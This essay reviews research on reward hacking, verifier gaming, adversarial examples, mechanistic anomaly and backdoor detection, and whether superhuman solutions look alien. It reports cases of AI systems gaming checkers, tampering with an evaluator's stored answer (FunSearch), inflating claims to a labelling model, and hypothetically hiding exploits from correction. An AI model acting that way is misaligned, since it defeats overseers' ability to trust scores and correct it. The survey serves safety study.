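Some developers have already dropped the KL penalty, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. They did so mainly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes an influential example. It argues that a model learning to reason at length may move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction "is not necessary".

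The DAPO team also changed the evaluator. They rewarded only correct final answers and avoided learned reward models because these are prone to reward hacking. They rewrote the mathematics problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check reliably.

Their model scored 50% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 30% for a baseline trained with the standard algorithm, GRPO. The team attribute this gain to five other changes and did not test the removal of the penalty separately, so the gain can't be credited to the missing penalty.

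One of those five changes does bear on strangeness. GRPO limits how much a single update can raise the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can effectively rise to certainty. This makes it hard for the model to take up unlikely choices. The change raised the limit to 28%, and the score rose from 36% to 38%.

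*APO* (2025) made a more direct comparison, using a model that handles images and text. Without the KL penalty, the model's reasoning improved faster and reached a higher level, but later declined as the model forgot earlier knowledge. The model also did worse on general benchmarks. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training collapsed easily without the penalty, and that a penalty with a weight of only 0.0001 prevented this. So the penalty can be useful for reasons unrelated to exploits.

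*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty, partly to stop the model from overfitting to "spurious reward signals", but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate and progress slows. This fits Silver's account of small discoveries, because the model is penalised for each new departure but does not keep being penalised for all the earlier ones. However, if an exploit survives until the next reset, the new reference policy includes it and the penalty no longer discourages it.

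Training without the penalty has continued, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default method.

### Whether reward hacking rose

For large reasoning models, the evidence doesn't separate the effect of dropping the KL penalty from the effect of reinforcement learning itself. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". GPT-5 and Olmo3, which were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), often just listed the label of each example, and a checker that tested only the labels accepted this. Models without RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, did not take the shortcut, but the two groups differ in much more than a KL penalty.

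Smaller experiments give some reason for concern. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo abandoned the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. They warn that doing the same with a learned reward model or a language-model judge risks reward hacking. In their own mathematics experiments, where the rule-based reward also rewarded correct formatting, training without such a restraint optimised too heavily for format, and accuracy fell.

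Their alternative is to penalise steepness instead of distance. They reason that exploits often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change to the model would make the score fall sharply. This penalty lets a model move any distance towards a broad plateau, and it did better than the KL penalty across their experiments. That supports the opponents' claim that distance is the wrong thing to penalise. However, the theory covers only sharp errors, and the method gives no protection where the evaluator is wrong over a wide region.

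There is also a mathematical limit on what the KL penalty can do. The policy that best balances score against the penalty adjusts the reference policy's probabilities according to score alone. If an exploit $a$ and a genuine solution $b$ have the same score, their odds therefore stay as they were:

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

Suppose the exploit is familiar and the genuine solution is strange, so the reference policy produces the exploit ten times as often. The optimal policy under a KL penalty will do the same, whatever the penalty's strength. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this known result as a baseline and study what happens when training departs from it, as it does in practice, where the KL penalty is often small or absent.

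Researchers trained a very small network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Before this training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share ended at 16%, a change within the margin of error, but with a larger learning rate it rose by about 60 percentage points.

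All the problems share the same network, so a wrong answer that earns a reward on one problem is discouraged on the other 63, whereas a wrong answer that the checker accepts everywhere is not. Removing the penalty can therefore reduce or increase exploits, depending partly on whether the evaluator's mistakes match those the model tends to repeat.

### Grounded rewards can be gamed

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably need long-term plans, and he considers MONA too limiting. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that a grounded reward invites exploits just as a rater's opinion does. A fitness assistant rewarded for the steps recorded by a wearable tracker can do well by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, and a language tutor rewarded for the pupil's Spanish exam result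 can bribe or threaten the examiner.

Silver and Sutton propose to let a neural network choose and combine such signals to suit the user's goal, then adjust the combination using the user's feedback. Byrnes replies that this flexibility doesn't help if a system can game every available combination. A system rewarded for human satisfaction could also game the feedback by pressuring people to say they are satisfied.

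The best available answer is that people can correct a reward when they see it going wrong. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people change the goals they set each other after noticing that someone is gaming those goals, but concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes accepts that this cycle of training, watching and fixing works today and will keep working for a while. He expects it to fail when a system can anticipate the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing.

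Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will notice a serious exploit while they can still fix it. The claim that they will is convincing for a tracker on a paint shaker, because the owner would soon notice the tracker was gone. It is much less convincing for a solution that nobody can check, because there may be nothing to notice until it causes harm.

Byrnes's objection doesn't show that a penalty on strangeness would help, though. Bribing an examiner is a very human way to pass an exam, so it would not be especially improbable under a model of human behaviour.

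### What the evaluator has to be like

The case against the penalty depends on the evaluator staying reliable as solutions become unfamiliar, or at least on its errors growing no faster than the merits it is meant to measure. The best examples come from fields where this condition is nearly certain to hold, such as Go and formal mathematics. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more, using a formal proving system to check them.

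Silver and Sutton acknowledge that reinforcement learning's earlier successes came from closed problems with precisely defined rewards, and that the same approach did not carry over to open-ended ones. Their proposal is meant to make reinforcement learning work on open-ended problems, so success in Go and chess can't show that exam results or health data would be reliable enough as rewards.

Experiments with weaker evaluators suggest that an evaluator's accuracy matters a good deal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with language models as graders. One grader agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgments. During training, the reward it gave rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. A better grader, with 92% agreement, reduced the hacking but did not end it. *Optimistic Verifiers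 Get Hacked* (2026) used a task where the true reward could be calculated exactly. In every replication, training on one over-generous checker led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward.

An overseer can't establish the evaluator's reliability from the training record alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a checker that accepts every correct answer but may also accept wrong ones. The prompts, responses and scores would look the same whether or not some accepted answers were wrong, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell. A KL penalty adds no information about correctness, so it can't guarantee fewer exploits without also losing correct answers. Independent audits of some accepted answers can supply the missing information, and in the paper's experiments a correction based on these audits reduced exploits and increased correct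 answers.

If an evaluator is more reliable for some solutions than for others, the penalty for strangeness could vary accordingly. *GARDO* (2025) takes this approach with image generators. It penalises only some images, because following the evaluator does no harm when the evaluator and the true reward agree on which of two images is better.

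## The case for asking where the score comes from

The third view is that an overseer may learn more from studying how the evaluator scored a particular solution than from measuring how unusual that solution is. Its supporters think that a solution's strangeness is weak evidence either way about whether it exploits the evaluator, and that the overseer should find out what causes the high score.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes discoveries and exploits to the same ingenuity. Whether that ingenuity produces a discovery or an exploit depends on whether the designers specified the task correctly. The specification includes the training environment and assumptions the designers never wrote down. AlphaGo, whose task was specified correctly, found Move 37. A faulty specification led a robot arm to an exploit. Its designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block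 on a blue one but rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

On this account, a strange solution mainly shows that the search was powerful. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slightly wrong specification when a weaker algorithm would not. A better algorithm should also find more of the real improvements that people have missed. If strangeness reflects the strength of the search, and strong searches produce both exploits and real improvements, the likelihood ratio for strangeness should be close to 1.

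In practice, an overseer facing an unexplained solution usually doesn't know whether the specification was correct. Krakovna and colleagues place the good and bad cases on a spectrum and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

### Record cap sets from a system that also cheated

FunSearch, Google DeepMind's program-writing system, produced both kinds of result. Its main success concerned cap sets, which are sets of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Each coordinate takes one of three values, and three points form a line when their values in every coordinate are all the same or all different. Mathematicians have long tried to find the largest cap sets.

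In FunSearch, a language model writes a short program that gives every point a priority, rather than listing the points directly. A fixed procedure uses the priorities to build a set. An automated evaluator then checks the set, and the language model writes variations on the programs that did well.

Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers read some of the high-scoring programs and found that one, for a variant of the problem, used each coordinate's position only through its remainder after division by 4. It therefore gave the same priority to points that differed only by certain rearrangements of their coordinates. The researchers confirmed that the set it built had the same symmetry. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets and quickly found much larger ones. This led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the lower bound on the size of cap sets. Jordan Ellenberg, a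 mathematician on the project, said of the programs, "When I study them, I learn something."

The same system also tampered with the stored answer that its evaluator used for grading.

An overseer could not have told from the look of the code which kind of result they had. The program that revealed the symmetry is full of unexplained constants, including a deduction of 6.3 when three particular coordinates equal 2, 1 and 1, and a reader might well suspect a trick. But anyone can check a cap set without understanding the program behind it, by working out the third point on the line through each pair of points and confirming that it is missing from the set. If the set passes, it is a valid cap set of that size, however the program arrived at it.

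### What knowing the cause adds

The odds formula can include this kind of evidence. Let $C$ be whatever the overseer learns about where the score comes from. Then

$$\frac{P(E \mid S, C)}{P(G \mid S, C)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(C \mid G)} \times \frac{P(S \mid E, C)}{P(S \mid G, C)}$$

Supporters of the third view expect the middle factor on the right to be far from 1 and the last factor to be close to 1. They think the cause is informative, and that strangeness adds little once the overseer knows the cause. In the NetHack case, for example, once the researchers knew that the success check accepted a hallucinated Oracle, the agent's strange diet gave them no further reason to reject its score.

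The last factor can still matter when the overseer knows only part of the cause. Suppose a reward model gives an essay a high score, and the overseer learns only that most of the score came from the second paragraph. That paragraph may contain an excellent argument or a phrase that the reward model overrates, and how unusual the paragraph is could help the overseer decide which.

An overseer who suspects that a flaw in the evaluator is producing a solution's score can correct the flaw and score the same solution again. If the score collapses, the flaw was producing it. This test only works for flaws that somebody has already thought of.

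### Patterns that people cannot see

A real cause can also look like nonsense. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the label a classifier gives them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations change patterns that people can't perceive but that do predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded these examples as aberrations.

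They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees after the worst small alteration $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

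A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor the features that people notice.

To test this, the researchers picked a new label for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it that label, and stored the altered image under the new label. To a person, the resulting collection looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new classifier on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

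In one version they picked the new labels at random, so what people could see in an image carried almost no information about its label. In the other they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for instance, might become a frog. There the visible features pointed consistently to the wrong answer, and a classifier that relied on them would have failed the test. These were the accuracies on real test images:

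| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The classifiers had learned something true about real photographs, even though a person would find only errors in their training data.

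This counts against treating an unintelligible reason as a bad one, and it also complicates the third view. An altered photograph of a dog may contain patterns that predict "frog" in ordinary photographs, but it is still a photograph of a dog. If the classifier were evaluating attempts to produce a picture of a frog, the altered photograph would be an exploit even though its score came from a real pattern. An overseer therefore needs to know both whether the pattern ever predicted success and whether it still does after a search has optimised for it.

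### Features, bugs and artefacts

Critics soon tested how far the result went. Gabriel Goh showed that the alterations could add a little visible information to the randomly labelled images. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the fixed-rule version controls for this, because its visible features favour the wrong label. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one classifier but not others, and new classifiers trained on them learned nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that these were bugs, but they had claimed only that fixing bugs would not be enough, because some adversarial examples come from useful features.

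Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, replicated the original experiments and measured how common each type is. They trained four more copies of the attacked classifier from different random starting points and checked whether an altered image changed the copies' outputs too. They classified alterations that did as using patterns in the data, and the rest as adversarial bugs, or blind spots in one particular network.

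The mix depended on how much the attacker could change each pixel. When values could move by up to 3 steps out of 255, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had little effect on the copies. At 8 steps, the figure was 0.2%. Bugs were also fragile. The researchers made examples designed not to affect the copies, then applied small rotations, crops and similar changes. About 86% went back to their correct label, while ordinary adversarial examples kept the false label about 95% of the time. Crawford and colleagues add that the two types probably lie on a continuum.

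Their method suggests a check for any learned evaluator, which is to retrain it from a different starting point and rescore the solution. If the high score disappears, it probably came from a quirk of the first copy. A score that survives can still come from an exploit, because copies trained on the same data tend to learn the same misleading patterns. The strongest attacks in the experiment were the ones that carried over to other copies.

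Researchers still disagree about what the invisible features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a model can't learn good general representations from them alone, as it should be able to if they were as useful as natural features.

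*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different mechanism. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and attacks activate many interfering features at once. On average, interference was about twice as high in non-robust models as in robust ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to the earlier account. On a synthetic dataset with known non-robust features, training against attacks made the model drop exactly those features, which had interfered more than the ones it kept. The paper still calls the origins of adversarial examples an open question.

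In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner drew a broader lesson from the dispute. A predictive pattern that people can't understand may be a property of the world that science has missed, or it may be an artefact of how deep networks process their inputs. He argued that researchers need a theory of such artefacts before they can tell which patterns deserve investigation. Lens flare is a familiar artefact. The bright discs in the photograph weren't in the scene, but a photographer who knows how lenses scatter light can use them to work out where the sun was. So an artefact may carry information, but using it safely depends on knowing how the instrument produced it, and nobody has a theory of artefacts in neural networks as good as the one for lenses.

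### Looking for unusual reasons inside the model

Another approach, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, is meant to detect that a reason is unusual without understanding it. Paul Christiano set it out for the Alignment Research Center in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras, and the prediction looks the same either way. He proposes starting with cases known to be free of tampering and finding the explanation for why the model predicts a diamond in them. For each new case, the overseer tests whether the same explanation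 still accounts for the prediction, and investigates if it doesn't.

The hard part is saying what counts as the same explanation. Daniel Filan (2023) interviewed ARC's Mark Xu about ARC's attempt to formalise heuristic mathematical reasoning, which ARC hoped would yield a precise definition of a mechanistic anomaly. They also discussed how such anomalies relate to bad behaviour, a question Filan lists among the core problems.

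Practical detectors use simpler substitutes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) recorded readings from inside a model on trusted, easy questions and fitted a normal distribution to them. It then scored each new answer by its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the new set of readings, $\mu$ is the trusted average and $\Sigma$ describes how the trusted readings vary. For a normal distribution, half the square of this distance equals surprisal, in nats, up to a constant. So the detector still measures strangeness, but in the model's internal activity instead of its output. That may be a better place to look, but we would need a separate likelihood ratio to know how strongly internal strangeness suggests an exploit.

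Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many such detectors. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. Most of the detectors learned only from easy Alice questions. They then had to pick out the Bob cases among harder questions with unfamiliar names.

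The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random anomalous case above a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among detectors that had seen only trusted data, the best average was about 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detection was usually excellent on arithmetic, and several tasks had at least one perfect detector. On judging the sentiment of a text, the average across detectors was 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, although both models had learned to behave differently for the two sets of names. (Some of Llama's other low scores are less telling, because on those tasks it never learned the faulty rule.)

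If the detector's scores for normal and anomalous cases follow Gaussian curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 means that it catches about 43% of anomalous cases when it wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. A flag then multiplies the odds of an anomaly by about 8.6, which is considerable. The absence of a flag multiplies them by only 0.6, so it is weak evidence that a case is normal.

Johnston and colleagues also found that detectors can succeed for the wrong reason. In the original dataset, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob. When the researchers used many names instead, detection became harder on most tasks, which suggests that some of the earlier success came from spotting the name. Adding more detectors may not help much, since most of those based on the model's activations drew nearly the same distinctions. The researchers conclude that these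 methods may be useful when little is at stake, but high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better tests.

The newest results are much stronger, but on a narrower problem. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether trusted examples can account for an output. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects its performance on the trusted examples and its confidence in the output under test. These two measurements should rise and fall together if the same mechanism is behind the trusted examples and the output, and correlate only weakly if the output depends on something else.

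They tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and a trigger activates. On BackdoorBench, a benchmark for image models, the method averaged 0.93 on a measure of defence effectiveness across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested, even when attackers had disguised the model's internal activity and detectors that read that activity failed.

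Keenan and colleagues explain the success by arguing that a backdoor must leave normal behaviour undisturbed, or ordinary tests would expose it. It therefore tends to use weights that can change without affecting normal performance, so small changes to them disturb the backdoor but not the trusted outputs. This argument doesn't obviously extend to exploits. A system that learns an exploit during training may use it all the time, as the NetHack agent did with the mold. The exploit is then its normal behaviour, so the overseer would have to find trusted examples elsewhere.

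### When a real advance has an unusual cause

Keenan and colleagues report early evidence that their method also flags images unlike the trusted ones. They present this as an advantage, but it is a drawback for an overseer judging possible discoveries. If a new kind of lock kept Christiano's diamond safe, the model's prediction would also have a reason absent from the trusted cases, and a detector might flag it just as it would flag tampering. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, suggested that the typical important case looks more like "wanting to do things for unusual reasons". If so, a detector would keep interrupting the work people most wanted done.

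A detector could also make the opposite error and miss tampering. A system that optimizes only what the cameras show might protect the diamond throughout training, because that was the easiest way to get the right picture, and then tamper with the cameras once tampering became easier. Its reason would be the same in both cases. The detector could catch the change only if it defined reasons finely enough to separate protecting the diamond from faking the picture, and it would then probably flag many harmless novelties.

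The third view works best when the evaluator is simpler than the solution. The rule for cap sets, the height of a Lego block and NetHack's success check are all simple enough for a person to examine. A reward model with billions of parameters is not, and finding out why it gave a solution a high score may be as hard as judging whether the solution is good. The cause of a high score can also lie outside both the solution and the scoring rule, as with an evolved circuit that passed as an oscillator by picking up radio signals from a nearby computer.

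### A minimum standard of explainability

One proposal would put the burden on the AI system by requiring its strategies to meet a minimum standard of explainability before anyone acted on them. A person with enough time would have to be able to understand why a strategy works. Supporters think the standard might rule out few strategies, because people have been able to understand most of those AI systems have found so far when given a proper explanation. The standard is also less restrictive than MONA, which rewards only steps whose value the overseer can foresee. Krenn's ten-dimensional state would have met it after a few days of study.

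Readability seems to have helped in FunSearch, where the researchers found the symmetry by reading the programs. But this depended on the problem. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that nobody had been sure whether the best cap sets had short descriptions. A search limited to readable solutions will miss good ones that have no short description.

Image classification may be such a case. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They argue that making models interpretable would therefore require building human preferences about features into training. In their mathematical model, this can reduce accuracy because it keeps the classifier from using everything that predicts the label, though they also describe a similar setting where it does not. Their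 experiments show that the invisible patterns carry a lot of information. But visible features may carry much of the same information, so the experiments don't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose without the invisible ones.

In Go, a strong move may rest on an overall judgement of the positions that could arise over the next fifty or a hundred moves. Players can learn to share that judgement through practice without being able to put it into words. A standard that required a verbal argument would exclude such moves, even though the rules of Go clearly determine who won.

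An AI can also use explanations to exploit its evaluator. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first began adding comments that claimed its simple puzzles needed advanced skills, and the second repeated the claims. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. An overseer who accepted any convincing explanation could be misled in the same way, so the overseer would need to test explanations, for instance by using them to predict how the solution will behave in new conditions.

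A less demanding standard would require an explanation of the score instead of the strategy. A cap set or a won game of Go would pass easily, even if the reasoning behind it were obscure. For a solution scored by a reward model, the overseer would need independent evidence that the score reflects success at the task, and getting that evidence could take as much work as evaluating the solution from scratch.

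## Whether superhuman solutions must look alien

How much strangeness can count against a solution depends partly on $P(S \mid G)$, the probability that a genuine solution looks strange. People who think this probability is high sometimes argue that superhuman solutions *must* look alien, because people would already have found anything that came naturally to them. A more modest claim is that such solutions often look alien at first. Some people also expect them to stay alien however long anyone studies them. An overseer who has to decide today mainly needs to know how solutions look at first, but whether the alienness lasts determines how much it would help to wait and study.

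Superhuman solutions need not look alien. Imagine a chess program that always played the move a grandmaster would choose on a good day and never blundered. It would beat every grandmaster over a long match without playing a move they found strange. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. Only the last two give much reason to expect unfamiliar play.

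### Perfect play in chess endings

Chess endings are a rare case where a machine's solutions are provably perfect. A database called an endgame tablebase lists, for every arrangement of a few pieces, who wins with best play and in how many moves. Programmers build one by working backwards. They find every position where Black is checkmated, then every position from which White can give mate, then every position from which Black can't stop White giving mate next move, and so on. Since 2018, tablebases have covered every position with up to seven pieces, including about 424 trillion with exactly seven.

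Some of this play baffles even grandmasters. In 1991 Lewis Stiller published a position in which White has a king, rook and knight against a king and two knights. White can win, but needs 243 moves to force mate or a winning capture. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé played through Stiller's long wins and said that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than a beginner does. "It's like being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian," he wrote. The longest known forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves.

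Other tablebase play looks ordinary. A king and queen can force mate against a lone king in at most ten moves, and beginners learn how. The longest forced win with three pieces takes 28 moves, compared with 262 for six pieces. Play is equally perfect in all these endings, so perfection alone doesn't make it alien. The number of moves a player would have to see ahead seems to matter more.

In at least one case, the human solution was more exotic than the computer's. Erik Pogosyants composed a puzzle in which White moves a knight and then delivers checkmate by castling. A tablebase showed that White can also win by pushing a pawn, though that win takes 33 moves.

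Many tablebases exaggerate how strange good play has to be because they rank winning moves by speed. A win in 40 moves by an easily understood method is just as good as a win in 39 by an incomprehensible one, but these tablebases rank the second higher. Ranking by speed can't explain every case, though. In one ending with a rook and pawn against a bishop and pawn, moving the king to h7 leads to mate in 72 moves, and every other move only draws.

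Some tablebases also ignore the fifty-move rule, which lets either player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Stiller's position has no pawns, and White can't force a capture for 243 moves, so Black could claim a draw in a tournament. Chess players call this a "cursed win". One of the most alien lines of play on record is therefore perfect under the rules the programmers encoded but can't force a win in a tournament. An overseer who wanted tournament wins and trusted such a tablebase would be relying on a flawed evaluator.

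People have also learned from tablebases. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops from one defensive position. Tablebases showed that the bishops generally win, in at most 78 moves. The grandmaster John Nunn has written three books on endings based on tablebase analysis, which suggests that people can use at least some of this play. Krabbé's verdict applies to the longest wins, and it is one player's impression rather than a test of what grandmasters can learn.

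### Strategies that people and machines both found

Superhuman play doesn't have to look alien. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, yet it rediscovered the human corner sequences. It later dropped only some of them, so a strong program can keep many human ideas while replacing others. Silver's account in Dharna and colleagues gives no count of how many sequences it kept.

Dharna and colleagues also describe two cases from much simpler games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher score in a single round, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before.

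Agents trained independently on the repeated prisoner's dilemma kept defecting. Researchers then built LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which each agent uses a model of its opponent to account for how its own actions will change what the opponent learns. To the researchers' surprise, these agents arrived at tit-for-tat, a strategy game theorists had known for decades, in which a player cooperates first and defects only if the other player does.

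A follow-up method, M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), removed the explicit model of the opponent. Its agents discovered a much less obvious strategy called zero-determinant extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson had described in 2012. An extortioner chooses its responses so that, whatever the opponent does, their average payoffs satisfy

$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P)$$

where $s_X$ is the extortioner's payoff, $s_Y$ is the opponent's, $P$ is what each gets when both defect, and $\chi$ is greater than 1. Suppose a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0, while mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. With $\chi = 3$, an opponent that always cooperates averages about 1.9 a round and the extortioner about 3.7. The opponent resents this, if it is a person, but it would get only 1 by always defecting.

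The M-FOS work appeared in 2022. Dharna and colleagues point out that if events had gone slightly differently, people would have recorded extortion as a machine's discovery instead of a rediscovery. The agents' behaviour would have been the same, but an overseer in 2011 would have had no name for it and might have found it very strange. Krenn's program likewise used a technique that physicists had published in 1991, though he didn't know of it. In such cases, how strange a solution seems depends heavily on which ideas people happen to have found already.

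These examples show that convergence happens, but not how often. A strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be very simple, so people and machines have relatively few good ones to find. Researchers can also recognise a rediscovery only if the idea already has a name. Chess has far more possibilities, and the match with human history is looser there. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) compared the openings that AlphaZero tried during training with those people have favoured over time. AlphaZero began with different openings than people did and played a greater variety of moves.

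### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Before Schut and colleagues, a team that included Kim, could teach grandmasters anything, they had to find ideas that only AlphaZero seemed to have. AlphaZero chooses moves by exploring a tree of possible continuations, and at each point it prefers one line of play to others. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity $z$ for the positions in the preferred line ($z^+$) and in a rejected one ($z^-$). They then looked for the vector $v$ that satisfies

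$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^{T} z_t^{+} \ge v^{T} z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

The constraint requires $v$ to be at least as strongly present in the preferred line as in the rejected one. The minimisation keeps $v$ sparse, which should remove anything irrelevant. Schut and colleagues treated each such vector as a candidate concept. They also reversed the inequality to look for concepts AlphaZero avoided.

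The candidates then had to pass two filters, first for teachability and then for novelty. To test teachability, the researchers trained another program on positions that illustrated a candidate concept and checked whether that program did better on new positions of the same kind. To test novelty, they checked whether the patterns in AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept better than the patterns in human games could. In the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues), the first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving about 1.7%.

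One surviving concept appears in a position where most players would keep attacking the black king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The researchers recruited four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions. They tested the players before and after showing them AlphaZero's moves without explanation, and the second test used new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Across the whole exercise each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles. The preprint gives the share of positions in which each player found AlphaZero's move:

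| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are consistent with three of the players being tested on 12 positions each and the fourth on 16. If so, the four together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The fourth player would have improved by one position.

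All four players improved, which is encouraging, but the experiment had no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The second set of positions may have been slightly easier. The players could also have worked out that the obvious move was usually wrong in these puzzles, which would raise their scores even if they hadn't learned any particular concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero and don't directly show that the players became stronger.

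The players' comments suggest that they did understand something. Kim describes a position in which a grandmaster would develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero put the bishop elsewhere and later gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade of nine points for six by the standard values. People usually make such a trade only for an immediate gain, such as checkmate, but AlphaZero got lasting control of the board and provoked weaknesses in Black's position. A grandmaster who studied the line called it clever. Players also described AlphaZero's ideas as "unnatural" and hard to spot.

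So a move can look absurd at first and make sense within an hour or so. But even after the lesson, the grandmasters chose a different move from AlphaZero's in more than half of the new positions. A longer course might have helped more, since Kim says coaches can take weeks, months or even years to teach one new thing to players this good.

The filters also limit how far the result applies to superhuman solutions in general. The researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn, which should favour concepts that people can learn too. They discarded 97.6% of the vectors, but many of these may not have represented useful knowledge, so the figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. The experiment shows that the best players can learn some machine knowledge, but not how much.

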